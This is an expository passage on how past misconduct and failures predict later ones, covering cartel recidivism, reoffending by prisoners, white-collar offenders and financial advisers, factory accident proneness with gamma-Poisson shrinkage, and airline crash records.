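Overlapping offences are also central to a dispute about cartels, which are groups of competitors that secretly agree on prices or divide up a market. The economist John Connor collected records of 648 international cartels that came to light between 1990 and 2009. In *Recidivism Revealed* (2010), he counted 389 companies that had taken part in more than one, or 18.4% of publicly named members. Most had been in only two, but 52 had been in at least seven, and six of those had been in 20 or more. Connor concluded that repeat offending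 was rising and that penalties were too weak.

Werden, Hammond and Barnett, three officials at the US Department of Justice's antitrust division, which prosecutes cartels, published a reply, *Recidivism Eliminated* (2011). They searched the division's records from 23 July 1999, when a US court first imprisoned a foreign executive for taking part in an international cartel. They found no company or individual that was convicted of a cartel offence in the United States in that period and then joined another cartel prosecuted there.

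The two sides counted different things. Connor counted any company that had been in two cartels, anywhere in the world, even if it was in both at once and had not yet been caught. Connor also assigned an acquired company's cartels to its new owner. When the chemical companies Hoechst and Rhône-Poulenc merged to form Aventis, each had been in a vitamin cartel, so Connor counted Aventis as a repeat offender from the start. Werden and colleagues counted only companies that joined a new cartel after a conviction, and only within the United States.

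In European Union data, the number of repeat offenders depends heavily on how they are defined. According to FREE Policy Briefs, the economist Catarina Marvão applied three definitions to the same 510 companies, all of which the European Commission had fined for cartels between 1998 and 2014.

| Definition of a repeat offender | Companies | Share of 510 |
|---|---|---|
| Fined for more than one cartel | 89 | 17.5% |
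| Started a cartel after an investigation into another | 10 | 2.0% |
| Definition used by Werden and colleagues | 5 | 1.0% |

The European figure is close to Connor's 18.4% under the broad definition and close to the American figure of zero under the narrow one. Most of the disagreement therefore comes from using different definitions, although even under the narrow definition Europe has a few repeat offences, while the United States has none on record.

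Neither side's figure establishes how often companies break the law again. Connor's share of repeat offenders had been 11.3% in a version of the data from about four years earlier, and Connor took the increase as a sign that the problem was growing. But a company never leaves the list of repeat offenders, so the share could rise as the data covered a longer period, even if companies' behaviour didn't change.

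Connor also ran a test that comes closer to measuring relapse. Among the 52 companies with the most cartels, Connor found none that had faced sanctions in the 1990s and then avoided them in the following decade. However, companies made this list based on their totals for both decades, so those that had stopped early were less likely to appear. A cartel that ended after 2000 could also have started before the company's first sanction.

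The finding of no repeat offenders in the United States depends on a narrow definition, which counts a company only if it joins a new cartel after being convicted. Werden and colleagues checked four companies with several US convictions and found that each had joined all its cartels before its first conviction. One of them, the chemical company Akzo Nobel, stayed in a second cartel for several months after a conviction in 2001, but it does not count as a repeat offender because it had joined that cartel in 1998. An overseer who wanted to know whether the conviction had made the company obey the law would probably count it.

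Some relapses may also have gone undetected. Connor cites estimates that authorities discover only 10 to 30% of cartels. If five convicted companies had joined new cartels and each had a 20% chance of discovery, there would be a 33% chance that none came to light. Finding no relapses is good evidence that relapse was not widespread, but it cannot show that relapse had ended. Werden and colleagues also had an interest in the result because they were defending their own division's work. However, Werden wrote in PYMNTS's *Recidivism, Multiple Offending, and Serial Offending in Antitrust* (2026) that the country still appeared to have had no relapse since 1999, although relapses had once been common.

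Lawyers still disagree about which definition is better. Ratner and Madiraju, whose firm Hausfeld sues cartels for damages, object in *99 antitrust problems* that the narrow definition leaves out companies that collude in several markets and do just as much harm. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) argues that repeat cases in the United States mostly reflect overlapping conspiracies, because a company under investigation for one cartel has good reason to disclose any others.

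The two definitions suit different decisions. A regulator choosing a penalty needs to know how often companies reoffend after a penalty, and for cartels the known rate is very low. When a regulator has just uncovered a cartel, the more useful figure is how many companies take part in several. About one in six companies in Marvão's data had been fined for more than one cartel, so there is good reason to search the rest of the business.

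## How often individuals repeat misconduct, compared with organisations

Studies of released prisoners usually cover a fixed period, unlike most studies of companies. Researchers take people released in a given year and search police records for new arrests over the next several years. These repeat rates are fairly precise, but people grow old and can go to prison, which limits the comparison with companies. Licensed professionals, such as financial advisers and doctors, are more like licensed companies because most of them keep working after a failure.

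### People released from prison

Of the people who left prison in 34 US states in 2012, 62% were arrested again within three years and 71% within five, according to the Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Recidivism of Prisoners Released in 34 States in 2012* (2021). Within five years, 46% went back to prison for a new sentence or for violating parole or probation. Some 11% of the group were arrested in another state, and a state that searched only its own records would miss those arrests. Similarly, a regulator that checks a company's record in only one country would miss any violations elsewhere.

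These are still the newest national figures. The Bureau of Justice Statistics' data tool (*View the redesigned and updated RPE tool*, 2026) covers people released in 2005, 2008 and 2012. Like other figures based on samples of releases, these overstate how many former prisoners reoffend.

The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Recidivism of Federal Offenders Released in 2010* (2021) covers 32,135 US citizens who left federal prison or began probation in 2010. Within eight years, 49.3% were arrested again, the same share as for people released in 2005.

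| Federal offenders | Arrested again within eight years |
|---|---|
| All | 49.3% |
| Under 21 at release | 72.5% |
| 60 or older at release | 15.9% |
| Least serious criminal history | 30.2% |
| Most serious criminal history | 76.2% |
| 60 or older, least serious history | 9.4% |
| Under 21, three most serious categories | 100% |
| Sentenced for firearms offences | 70.6% |
| Sentenced for fraud, theft or embezzlement | 35.5% |

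The 100% rate probably describes very few people, since it is hard to build up a serious record before 21. Even without that row, the rates vary so much that the 49.3% average is a poor guide to any particular offender. Age also matters among state prisoners, though less. Police arrested 81% of those aged 24 or younger within five years, compared with 61% of those aged 40 or older.

First rearrests were most common in the first year after release (18.2% of offenders) and became rarer in every later year. This decline could happen even if no individual's risk fell, because high-risk people tend to be rearrested sooner. If 100 people have a 40% chance of arrest each year and another 100 have a 5% chance, police would arrest 45 of the 200 (22.5%) in the first year. Forty of those 45 would come from the high-risk group, so in the second year police would arrest only about 18.5% of the remaining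 155, even though nobody's risk had changed. A long period without arrest is therefore good evidence that someone was never a high-risk offender, but weaker evidence that they have changed.

### White-collar offenders

*White Collar Crime and Criminal Careers* (Weisburd, Waring and Chayet, 1993) found that 48.3% of the white-collar offenders it studied had more than one arrest over their lifetimes. The sample was almost 1,000 people whom US federal courts had convicted between 1976 and 1978 of one of eight offences, including bank embezzlement, tax fraud and antitrust crimes such as price-fixing. Many researchers and judges used to assume that white-collar criminals offend once and never return to court.

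That figure includes arrests before the conviction that brought the offenders into the study. The researchers then followed them to 1990, splitting them into six groups according to how likely a prison sentence had been and whether the judge had imposed one. The share with a new arrest or a similar entry in their FBI record ranged from 26.5% to 40.6% across the groups, and was about a third overall. This is close to the Sentencing Commission's figure of 35.5% for fraud, theft and embezzlement, although the two samples are more than 30 years apart and the earlier one was followed for longer. The true rate may have been somewhat lower. Records were missing for about 30% of the original sample, partly because the FBI had removed the files of older offenders, who tend to reoffend less.

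Only about three in ten of those who reoffended were next arrested for a white-collar crime, or roughly a tenth of everyone the researchers followed. Some of the other arrests had little to do with business conduct. One man convicted of an antitrust offence counted as a repeat offender because of an earlier arrest for drunk driving.

Weisburd and colleagues also read probation officers' presentence reports. Many people with a single arrest had led conventional lives and broken the law during a financial or personal crisis, or when they had an unusual opportunity. Others looked for opportunities, and some ran one fraud after another. A third of the repeat offenders had six or more arrests, often for a mixture of fraud, theft, drugs and violence. These differences resemble the EPA's distinction between accidental and recalcitrant violators, and a court may not be able to tell from one conviction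 which kind of offender it is dealing with.

The antitrust offenders are the most relevant to companies, since 71% of them owned or helped run a business. 7.7% of them had an earlier conviction, compared with 45.6% of those convicted of credit fraud. Executives may reoffend more often than their conviction records show, because white-collar crimes are hard to uncover and prosecutors sometimes bring a civil case instead of a criminal one, which leaves no arrest on the record.

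A longer criminal record predicted an earlier return to crime. Differences between people with more and less serious records appeared mainly in the first five to seven years, after which the researchers could not distinguish the two groups. Drug use also predicted an earlier return, while married people and women took longer to reoffend.

### Financial advisers

US financial advisers have to disclose customer complaints, regulatory penalties and criminal cases on a public register. Egan, Matvos and Seru (2016), in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, used the register to study about 1.2 million advisers from 2005 to 2015. They counted six of its 23 types of disclosure as misconduct, including final penalties from a regulator and complaints that ended in a payment to the customer, but not complaints that the customer lost or withdrew.

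By this definition, 7.28% of advisers had a record of misconduct. About a third of these were repeat offenders according to the paper's abstract, but its text gives 27% for advisers registered at the time. Egan and colleagues calculate that only about 2% would be repeat offenders if misconduct were random. This benchmark is too low because it allows for just 3.6 more years of work after a first offence, while the 27% covers whole careers. But even over 20 years, an adviser with the average risk of 0.60% a year would have only about an 11% chance of a new offence, so luck cannot explain most of the repeats.

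The paper's best-known result is that past offenders are five times as likely to commit new misconduct, but this figure combines two comparison groups. Egan and colleagues first compared advisers who had a record with advisers who did not, at the same firm, in the same county and in the same year, allowing for their qualifications and experience. Those with a record had a yearly rate of new misconduct 2.40 percentage points higher. The researchers then added this difference to the 0.60% average for all advisers, including past offenders, and divided the total by the same average:

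relative risk = (0.60 + 2.40) ÷ 0.60 = 5

The figure of five is therefore relative to the average adviser in the country. Matvos and Seru (2019), in *The Labor Market for Financial Misconduct*, describe it as relative to advisers in the same firm, place and year, which is not quite what the calculation gives. The relative risk would be higher if past offenders were compared only with advisers who have clean records. If the difference of 2.40 percentage points held across the industry, advisers with clean records would have a misconduct rate of about 0.43% a year and past offenders about 2.83%, or 6.6 times as much.

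Only about 3% of past offenders have new misconduct in a given year. The risk falls from 11% one year after an offence to about 4% after five years and 1.5% after nine, when it is still two and a half times the average. Some of the early repeats may not be new offences, because customers who bought the same bad investment can complain in different years, but this is unlikely to explain why the risk is still above average after nine years. The risk may also fall partly because the worst offenders leave the industry and can no longer add to the register.

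### Doctors and bad luck

*Association of Past and Future Paid Medical Malpractice Claims* cites earlier research which found that, among doctors in the same specialty, those with several paid claims faced a higher risk of another than those with one. This is hard to reconcile with the argument, often made by doctors, that a malpractice claim, especially a single one, is bad luck. If it were, past claims should not predict future ones. But the finding does not prove that doctors with several paid claims were worse doctors, because lawyers may be more willing to sue a doctor who is known to have paid before.

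Egan and colleagues argue that malpractice is mostly random. They point out that about 1% of doctors face a malpractice case each year, similar to the rate of misconduct among advisers, but that more than half of all doctors are eventually affected. These two figures probably count different things. If 1% of doctors faced a case each year and every doctor had the same risk, only about a third would face one in a 40-year career, and even fewer would if some doctors had most of the cases. The larger figure may include claims that never led to a payment, so it is weak evidence that malpractice is random.

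### Whether misconduct follows the person or stays with the firm

Research on financial advisers supports two explanations for misconduct, that it follows the person and that it comes from the firm's practices. If it follows the person, a company can lower its risk by dismissing offenders, but other companies may then hire them. New staff may behave just as badly if the firm's practices are the cause.

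Past offenders commit more new misconduct than colleagues at the same firm in the same county, so much of the risk comes from the individual. Firms seem to recognise this, since 48% of advisers leave their jobs in the year after misconduct, compared with 19% of other advisers. However, 44% of those who leave find another job as an adviser within a year, so only 27% of offenders have left the industry by then. About 9% of all advisers leave it in an ordinary year.

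Dismissals are also only loosely related to the harm done. Advisers whose misconduct led to larger payments were more likely to lose their jobs. But Matvos and Seru report that 55% of women left their firms after misconduct, compared with 46% of men, even though the women's misconduct cost firms less on average.

Firms that hire offenders are on average smaller than the firms that let them go, pay almost $15,000 less a year and already employ more people with misconduct records. They are also less likely to dismiss an adviser for new misconduct, which makes them attractive to anyone who expects to offend again. Offenders may also bring clients, since *Misconduct and market implications* (2026) reports that a significant part of the money an adviser manages follows the adviser to a new firm. Egan and colleagues suggest that firms with poor records survive because some customers do not know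 that the register exists or how to read it. In support, they find more misconduct at firms that serve ordinary households, and in counties with more retired people and fewer graduates.

Firms differ widely in the share of their financial advisers who have misconduct records. In 2015 it was almost one in five at Oppenheimer & Co. and about one in 36 at USAA Financial Advisors. These differences persist. If the share of a firm's advisers with new misconduct is one percentage point higher in one year, it is on average 0.33 points higher in the next, after allowing for features such as the firm's size. The true persistence may be stronger, because one or two cases can greatly change a small firm's rate from year to year. Firms with an owner or executive who has a misconduct record have a misconduct rate about 37% higher than average.

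None of this proves that a bad firm makes its staff worse, because a firm that keeps hiring risky people will have a poor record every year even if it doesn't influence how they behave. To measure that influence, researchers need to study people whose colleagues change for reasons unrelated to their own honesty.

Dimmock, Gerken and Graham (2018), in *Is Fraud Contagious?*, studied mergers of advisory firms in which staff at some branches gained colleagues with a history of misconduct while staff at other branches of the same firm did not. Gerken explains in the University of Kentucky's *Gatton Prof Finds Financial Fraud Can Be Contagious* that studying mergers helps to separate contagion from the tendency of similar people to work together. Advisers were more likely to commit misconduct if their new colleagues had a record of it. An earlier version of the paper found a stronger effect between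 employees who were demographically similar.

The merger evidence is more convincing than a simple comparison of good and bad firms, because advisers do not usually decide whether their employers merge or which new colleagues join their branch. It does not rule out the effects of other changes that came with those colleagues, such as a new branch manager. If misconduct does spread between colleagues, the comparison within firms understates the harm an offender does, because the gap between the offender and honest colleagues shrinks as those colleagues get worse, even though total misconduct rises.

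### What carries over to organisations

Weisburd and colleagues warn that it is difficult to use research on companies to infer how individuals will respond to penalties, and the same caution applies to using research on individuals to draw conclusions about companies. Some broad patterns appear in both. A past record predicts later offences for people and, in several studies, for companies, and a minority of each commits a large share of the offences. Recent offences also seem to predict later ones better than old offences do, both for advisers and for the Dutch chemical plants. But other features of individual offending have no close equivalent in organisations.

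An offender released at 60 is much less likely to be arrested than one released at 20, but this effect of ageing is no reason to expect a 60-year-old company to be safer, because younger employees replace those who retire. The Dutch plants also shared no pattern of violations declining over time. Time since the last offence may still help predict whether a company will reoffend, but the company's age should not count in its favour without separate evidence.

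Imprisonment also affects the comparison, because someone in prison has few chances to commit fraud, while a convicted company usually keeps operating throughout the investigation, trial and penalty and can fail again at any point. The nearest equivalent for a company is losing its licence, which removes the opportunity to fail again. It is not clear that prison changes white-collar offenders. Weisburd and colleagues found that those who went to prison were no less likely to reoffend than similar offenders who did not.

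Unlike an individual, a company can also replace the people who caused a failure. After the study of advisers first appeared, Oppenheimer said it had changed senior leaders and branch managers and made significant changes among its advisers. Replacing known offenders can help, but the effect is limited. Suppose a firm has 100 advisers and eight of them have records, which is about average for firms of at least that size. At the yearly rates estimated above, 2.83% for advisers with records and 0.43% for those without, the firm should expect about 0.62 new cases a year. Replacing all eight with people who had clean records would cut that to 0.43, a reduction of just under a third, because most of the expected misconduct comes from the other 92 advisers. The reduction could be larger if misconduct spreads between advisers, or smaller if tolerant managers stay.

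If a firm dismisses an adviser who then reoffends at another firm, the first firm's record improves but customers as a whole are no safer. Whoever oversees a whole industry should therefore track people as well as companies. The adviser register makes this possible because it keeps each person's history when they change employers. Without such a register, a new employer may have no way of knowing about a past failure.

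The largest errors in applying a person's repeat rate to a company come from the company's size. More advisers mean more chances of a case, just as more plants do. If each adviser has the average risk of 0.60% a year, independently of the others, a firm with 155 advisers, the average size in the study, has about a 61% chance of at least one new case in a year. Using the 3% rate for individual past offenders would greatly understate that firm's risk. Having several sites adds to the problem. A fault at one branch may be absent from the others, in which case an overseer needs a rate for each branch. It may instead have spread to all of them through shared managers and procedures, in which case the branches' risks are not independent, and multiplying them as if they were will give the wrong answer for the company.

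Applying a rate for individuals to a company can also overestimate the risk of recurrence. An overseer who applied the 71% rearrest rate for state prisoners to companies investigated for a cartel would expect most of them to reoffend, but in the European data only 2% of fined companies started a new cartel after an investigation into another. The rearrest rate includes arrests for any crime, however minor, while the cartel rate covers only one kind of offence, which is hard to detect. An overseer cannot correct for this by scaling the individual rate, because the adjustment would depend on the company's size, the type of failure and how often it is detected, and estimating it would already require data on companies.

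## Whether past accidents predict later ones

Past accidents predict later ones among factory workers, but researchers have found little sign of this among large US airlines. Much of the difference is because airline accidents are rarer. Serious accidents are harder to hide than broken rules, so undetected failures distort accident records less than they distort records of corporate crime. Chance distorts accident records more, because most organisations have few or no serious accidents, and a single one can greatly change an organisation's record.

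### Three explanations for a bad record

An organisation may have more accidents than its peers purely by chance. It may also run a higher risk year after year, perhaps because its equipment is old or its work is more dangerous. Because of such lasting differences, past failures predict later ones without causing them. A failure can also change the chance of the next one, which is called state dependence. A fire could raise the risk if experienced staff leave afterwards, or lower it if managers replace faulty equipment.

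Greenwood and Yule (1920), in *An Inquiry into the Nature of Frequency Distributions Representative of Multiple Happenings*, worked out what pattern of accidents each explanation would produce. They tested their results on factory records, including those of nearly 650 women who made high-explosive shells for five weeks. If all the women had the same constant risk and their accidents were independent, the counts would follow a Poisson distribution. With an average of m accidents per woman, the share of women with exactly k accidents would be:

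share with k accidents = e^(−m) × m^k ÷ k!

The average was 0.465 accidents. The table compares the women's records with this formula and with a model in which each woman has her own constant risk.

| Accidents in five weeks | Women | Expected if all had the same risk | Expected if risk varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 447 | 406 | 442 |
| 1 | 132 | 189 | 140 |
| 2 | 42 | 45 | 45 |
| 3 | 21 | 7 | 14 |
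| 4 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| 5 or more | 2 | 0.1 | 2 |

If all the women had faced the same risk, about eight would have been expected to have three or more accidents, but 26 did, so chance alone is a poor explanation. A model in which risk varies between people fits much better, and it fit reasonably well across 14 sets of factory data.

A good fit does not prove that the women differed from the start. Greenwood and Yule also tried a formula in which a first accident made another more likely, and it fitted the shell workers' records fairly well too. They rejected its logic because it fixed the total number of accidents, so a higher risk for one woman meant a lower risk for her colleagues. But the problem is general. Long points out in *Derivation of the negative binomial distribution from the compound Poisson process* that lasting differences between people and the effect of earlier accidents (state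 dependence) can produce exactly the same distribution of counts. Counts from a single period therefore cannot separate the two explanations.

Greenwood and Yule also criticised researchers who inferred that a disease gave immunity because few people caught it twice. If 1% of people catch a disease each year, only one in 10,000 would catch it in both of two given years, even if the disease gave no immunity. Likewise, an overseer cannot conclude that a company has learned from a rare accident merely because the company has not had another.

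### Accident-prone people

Later researchers studied "accident proneness", the tendency of some people to have repeated accidents, in schoolchildren, drivers and footballers as well as workers. *Accident proneness, does it exist?* (Visser, Pijl and colleagues, 2007) reviewed 79 articles with data on accident rates. A meta-analysis cited in *What Influences the Association between Previous and Future Crashes among Cyclists?* found more people with repeated injuries than chance would produce, with an odds ratio of 1.40 (95% confidence interval 1.34 to 1.46). If chance alone gave 10% of people repeated injuries, this odds ratio would raise the figure to about 13.5%.

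The excess appears much larger in recent German figures. According to *Accidents among adults in Germany*, 10.1% of adults had an accidental injury that needed medical treatment within twelve months, and almost a third of the injured had more than one. If everyone had the same risk, only about 5% of the injured would have had more than one. Age and sex explain little of the gap. Men under 30 had one of the highest rates, 15.1%, but even if every adult had that risk, only about 8% of the injured would have had more than one injury. Dangerous jobs, sport and poor health may explain more. Some people may also have included injuries from before the twelve months began.

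Repeated injuries show that risk varies from person to person, but they don't show that character is the cause. A roofer can have more falls than a librarian while being more careful, and an oil refinery may have more fires than a warehouse even if its managers are better. Part of any lasting difference comes from the work itself, so an overseer who wants to judge management has to compare organisations that do similar work.

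### A worked example with 1,000 plants

Lasting differences in risk between plants can make a past failure look like the cause of the next one. Suppose that 900 plants average 0.1 failures a year each and another 100 average 1.0. Their risks never change, and no failure affects any other. The chance of at least one failure in a year is 1 − e^(−0.1), or about 9.5%, at a safer plant and 1 − e^(−1), or about 63%, at a riskier one. The table gives the expected results over two years, rounded to whole plants.

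| | Safer plants | Riskier plants | All plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Fail this year | 86 | 63 | 149 |
| Fail this year and next | 8 | 40 | 48 |
| No failure this year | 814 | 37 | 851 |
| No failure this year, but fail next year | 77 | 23 | 101 |

Of the 149 plants that failed this year, 48 (32%) fail again next year, compared with 101 (12%) of the other 851. The relative risk is about 2.7, although no failure caused another.

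A past failure helps predict the next one, but it is a poor way to identify the riskier plants. Of the 149 plants that failed, 86 (58%) are of the safer kind, because there are many more safer plants to begin with. A second year of records helps considerably, since 40 (83%) of the 48 plants that fail in both years are of the riskier kind.

The same example also shows regression to the mean: an unusually bad record tends to be followed by a more ordinary one because the bad record was partly due to chance. The 149 plants average 1.28 failures each this year but only 0.48 next year. If a regulator inspected all of them in between, failures would fall by 62% even if the inspections had no effect. Average failures at the other 851 plants would rise from zero to 0.14. To measure the effect of the inspections, the regulator would need to compare the inspected plants with similar plants that had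 also failed but that it had not inspected.

A past failure still helps predict later ones, even after regression to the mean. The plants that failed have a rate of 0.48 failures a year, more than three times that of the plants that did not.

### How following the same firms separates the explanations

The overseer could not tell from two years of records whether lasting differences between plants or state dependence had produced these results. If all 1,000 plants were identical, but a failure raised the chance of failing the following year from 12% to 32%, about 149 plants would still fail in a typical year and the repeat rate would still be 32%. The overseer would need to follow each plant for a third year to distinguish the two explanations.

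| Record over the past two years | Chance of failing next year with lasting differences | Chance of failing next year with state dependence |
|---|---|---|
| No failures | 10% | 12% |
| Failed, then did not | 22% | 12% |
| Did not fail, then failed | 22% | 32% |
| Failed in both years | 54% | 32% |

If each organisation's risk is constant, the number of past failures helps predict later ones, but their timing does not. Under this kind of state dependence, only the most recent year matters. Researchers can therefore compare organisations that have had the same number of failures at different times. If those with more recent failures do worse, constant differences cannot be the whole explanation.

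This test is harder to apply to real organisations because their risks change. A plant run by a careless manager for three years may have several failures in that time, then none after the manager leaves. Recent failures would predict the next one better than old failures would. It would look as if each failure had caused the next, even though the manager caused them all. Something similar could explain why financial advisers' risk of further misconduct declines in the years after an offence.

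Comparing companies with each other and following the same companies over time can point to different explanations. Suppose companies with more past violations than others also have more later, but fewer than they themselves had before. Lasting differences between companies could explain why some continue to have more violations than others. The decline within companies could mean that citations or earlier failures led them to improve, which would be state dependence that lowers risk. But violations may also have been falling throughout the industry, or researchers may have started following the companies in an unusually bad period.

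The arithmetic can also produce some of the decline within a company. If researchers compare each year with the company's own five-year average, and one year is above that average, the other four must average below it. Bad years will then seem to lead to better ones even if the company's risk never changes. This effect weakens as the record gets longer.

Comparing the years before and after a company's first recorded accident causes the opposite error. The earlier years have no recorded accidents by definition, so the risk seems to rise afterwards even if it was constant.

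Another approach is to compare organisations that have had an accident with similar ones that have not. *What Influences the Association between Previous and Future Crashes among Cyclists?* makes this kind of comparison between cyclists, using propensity scores. A cyclist's score is the probability of having had an earlier crash, given characteristics such as age. If two cyclists have the same score but only one has crashed before, differences in those characteristics are less likely to explain a difference in their later crashes. The method cannot adjust for characteristics that nobody measured, which for companies could include the quality of management.

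### Estimating one organisation's failure rate

If lasting differences are the main explanation, an overseer can combine an organisation's own record with the average for its group. The usual method is the gamma-Poisson model, which Greenwood and Yule used to calculate the varying-risk column in the table of shell workers.

The model starts with an organisation whose true failure rate is λ. If it has exposure t, such as ten plant-years, the probability of exactly x failures is:

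e^(−λt) × (λt)^x ÷ x!

The overseer does not know λ, but has some idea of how rates vary in the group. The model assumes that they follow a gamma distribution, in which the relative likelihood of each rate is proportional to:

λ^(a−1) × e^(−bλ)

The overseer estimates the shape a and the rate b from the group. The group's average failure rate is a ÷ b, and the variance of the failure rates is a ÷ b². For the same average, a larger b therefore means a smaller spread.

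By Bayes' rule, multiplying the two expressions gives the relative likelihood of each rate once the overseer has seen the organisation's record. After dropping everything that does not depend on λ, the result is proportional to:

λ^(a+x−1) × e^(−(b+t)λ)

This is another gamma distribution, with a + x in place of a and b + t in place of b. The organisation's expected failure rate is therefore:

expected rate = (a + x) ÷ (b + t)

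In effect, the overseer starts with a failures in b units of exposure and then adds the organisation's own x failures in t units.

The values of a and b can come from the counts themselves. With equal risk, the variance of the counts should be about the same as their average, so any excess is an estimate of how much the true rates vary. If every organisation has one unit of exposure, then:

b = average ÷ (variance − average)

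a = average × b

For the shell workers, the average was 0.465 and the variance 0.691, which gives a b of about 2.06 and an a of about 0.96. With five weeks as one unit of exposure, the formula predicts 0.31 accidents (0.96 ÷ 3.06) in the next five weeks for a woman who had none, and 1.29 (3.96 ÷ 3.06) for a woman who had three. The second woman should expect far fewer accidents than she has just had, but almost three times the average.

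This adjustment is called shrinkage, because it moves each observed rate towards the group's average. Writing the formula differently shows how far:

expected rate = [b ÷ (b + t)] × group average + [t ÷ (b + t)] × observed rate

After five weeks, the group average gets 67% of the weight and the woman's own record gets 33%. After a year, the group average would get 17%.

Shrinkage is especially important for small organisations. The 35 large US airlines studied in *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose 1990) had an average of 3.42 accidents per million departures in 1981–86. World Airlines, one of the smallest, had two accidents in 1981–85. *Fear of Flying?* (Rose 1991) gives its accident rate as more than 51 per million departures, which implies only about 39,000 departures in the five years. The next highest rate was 12.5.

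If true accident rates vary between airlines with a standard deviation of half the average, a is 4 and b is about 1.17 million departures. World's expected rate is then (4 + 2) ÷ (1.17 + 0.039), or about 5.0 accidents per million departures, roughly a tenth of its observed rate of 51. The expected rate is so much lower because World made few flights, which makes its two accidents weak evidence. A much larger airline with 20 accidents in 2.5 million departures has an observed rate of only 8.0, but its expected rate is 6.5, which is higher than World's. If the standard deviation were equal to the average, World's expected rate would rise to about 9, still far below its observed rate.

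The formula assumes that risk follows a gamma distribution across organisations, which Greenwood and Yule chose largely because it was convenient. It also assumes that each organisation's risk is constant and that its failures are independent. If one failure makes another more likely, the counts will vary more than chance predicts, and the overseer will overestimate the lasting differences between organisations. The choice of group matters as well, because the estimate for a small airline flying in dangerous conditions should not be moved towards the average for large airlines on easy routes. The formula works for any type of exposure, so for an AI developer t could be the number of model releases.

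### Why airline crashes predict so little

Airlines are a good test because their accidents are public and their number of flights is known. The 35 airlines in Rose's study averaged 1.35 accidents each a year between 1957 and 1986. The count included any event that killed or seriously injured someone or substantially damaged an aircraft. Fatal accidents averaged 0.165 a year, or about one every six years.

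After Rose accounted for profits, experience and operating conditions such as the length of flights, the remaining variation in airlines' accidents was no greater than chance would produce. If an airline had more accidents than expected in one year, only about 8% of the excess carried over into the next. Past accidents therefore added little to predictions based on the airline's circumstances.

Alaskan airlines had roughly three and a half times as many accidents per departure as comparable airlines elsewhere. In a simple comparison, an Alaskan airline's past accidents would predict its later ones, but mainly because it kept flying in Alaska. Airlines also had more accidents after less profitable years, and this held when Rose compared each airline with its own average. That counts against the explanation that some managers are simply good at both safety and making money. The average effect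 was small, since a rise of 7.6 percentage points in the operating profit margin went with about 7% fewer accidents.

Fatal crashes are an even weaker guide. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Aviation Safety Data Accessibility Study Index* uses data from MIT statistician Arnold Barnett to rank eight major US airlines by passengers' risk of death. The two airlines with the worst records in 1984–1993 had no passenger deaths in 1974–1983. The airline with the second-worst record in the earlier decade had no deaths in the later one. One crash can move an airline from the top of the ranking to the bottom, so such reversals can happen even if no airline became more or less safe.

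The FAA compares crashes to rolls of a die. If six equally safe airlines of the same size have six crashes between them, the probability that one airline has at least four is about 5%. The FAA puts it at around 10%, which is too high, but even 5% is not low enough to rule out chance. Most real differences between airlines are much smaller than this.

Barnett and Czerwinski, in *Airline Health and Safety*, examined seven US airlines over 20 years and 83 million flights. They weighted each accidental crash by the share of people on board who died, so a crash that killed half of them counted as half a crash. The total was 6.4. US Airways had 2.46, compared with 1.02 expected from its share of flights, while Southwest had none, compared with 0.82 expected. Barnett and Czerwinski concluded that chance could easily explain these differences, though this did not prove that chance was the cause.

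Even Southwest's perfect record is weak evidence that it is safer than average. If crashes follow a Poisson distribution, an airline with as many flights as Southwest and average risk has about a 44% chance of no crashes in 20 years. Halving the risk raises that chance only to about 66%, so 20 years without a crash barely distinguishes the two levels of risk.

One crash is also only weak evidence that an airline is more dangerous than others. Suppose that one airline in ten has twice the normal risk. After one crash, the chance that the airline involved is one of these rises from 10% to only about 18%. An airline that makes a million flights a year at twice the average risk in Barnett and Czerwinski's data would have about a 46% chance of going five years without a crash, so an overseer who waited for crashes could miss a serious deterioration for years.

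Comparisons between groups of airlines can also depend on very few crashes. Rose describes an analysis by Barnett and Higgins of jet airlines that started after the US deregulated the industry in 1978. A passenger's risk of death per flight was one in 870,000 on the new airlines, nearly 14 times the risk of one in 11.8 million on established ones. But the figure for the new airlines came from three crashes, at three of the 19 companies. Most studies of all accidents, including non-fatal ones, found that new airlines were no worse.

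Czerwinski and Barnett (2006), in *Airlines as Baseball Players*, tried to get more information from the same small number of crashes by adapting a method that the Oakland Athletics baseball team used to evaluate players. They separately tested how often each airline had life-threatening events and how well it recovered from them, rather than counting only deaths. Between 1983 and 2002, long-established US airlines were about equally safe, and not demonstrably safer than new ones.

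These results come from airlines with very similar aircraft, pilots and regulation, so they do not mean that all airlines are equally safe. The FAA reports consistently lower accident rates for airlines from developed countries than for those from less developed ones, and for major US jet airlines than for small regional ones. Group averages draw on many more flights than any one airline's record, so when accidents are rare, an operator's group can be more informative about its risk than whether it has already had an accident.

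### Whether minor events predict serious ones

If serious accidents are too rare to predict later ones, an overseer could count minor accidents or breaches of safety rules instead. Bates and Neyman (1952), in *Contributions to the Theory of Accident Proneness*, considered this for work such as flying, where someone's first serious accident is often the last. Their model assumed that each person's expected number of minor accidents is a fixed multiple of their expected number of severe ones. If so, the overseer can predict severe accidents from the total number of minor accidents, weighting every kind equally.

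Bates and Neyman admitted that the assumption was very strong. They had no data to test it directly on minor and severe accidents, although it fitted several similar datasets. It could easily fail for companies, because the causes of common injuries may have little to do with the causes of disasters. For example, a plant can reduce slips and cuts without checking the valves that prevent an explosion.

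Non-fatal events do not seem to predict fatal ones at major US airlines. Barnett compared the airlines' rates of non-fatal events between 1990 and early 1996 with their passengers' risk of death. All four measures of non-fatal events were negatively correlated with that risk, whereas a useful predictor would be positively correlated with it.

| Events per 100,000 flights | Correlation with passengers' risk of death |
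|---|---|
| Incidents | −0.10 |
| Accidents and incidents together | −0.21 |
| All non-fatal accidents | −0.29 |
| Serious non-fatal accidents only | −0.34 |

The FAA concluded that an individual airline's past non-fatal accidents and incidents did not statistically predict crashes. The correlations were negative, but the FAA warned that this does not mean more accidents make an airline safer. With so few airlines and fatal crashes, chance could produce correlations of this size even if the true relationship were weakly positive.

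Differences in reporting could also hide a relationship for incidents, which are hazardous events that cause no serious harm. Rose points out that airlines that care more about safety may report more incidents. International flights had only 1 to 5% as many reported incidents as comparable domestic flights, probably in part because the FAA was less able to detect unreported ones. Reporting is a less convincing explanation for the results on serious accidents, which are hard to conceal.

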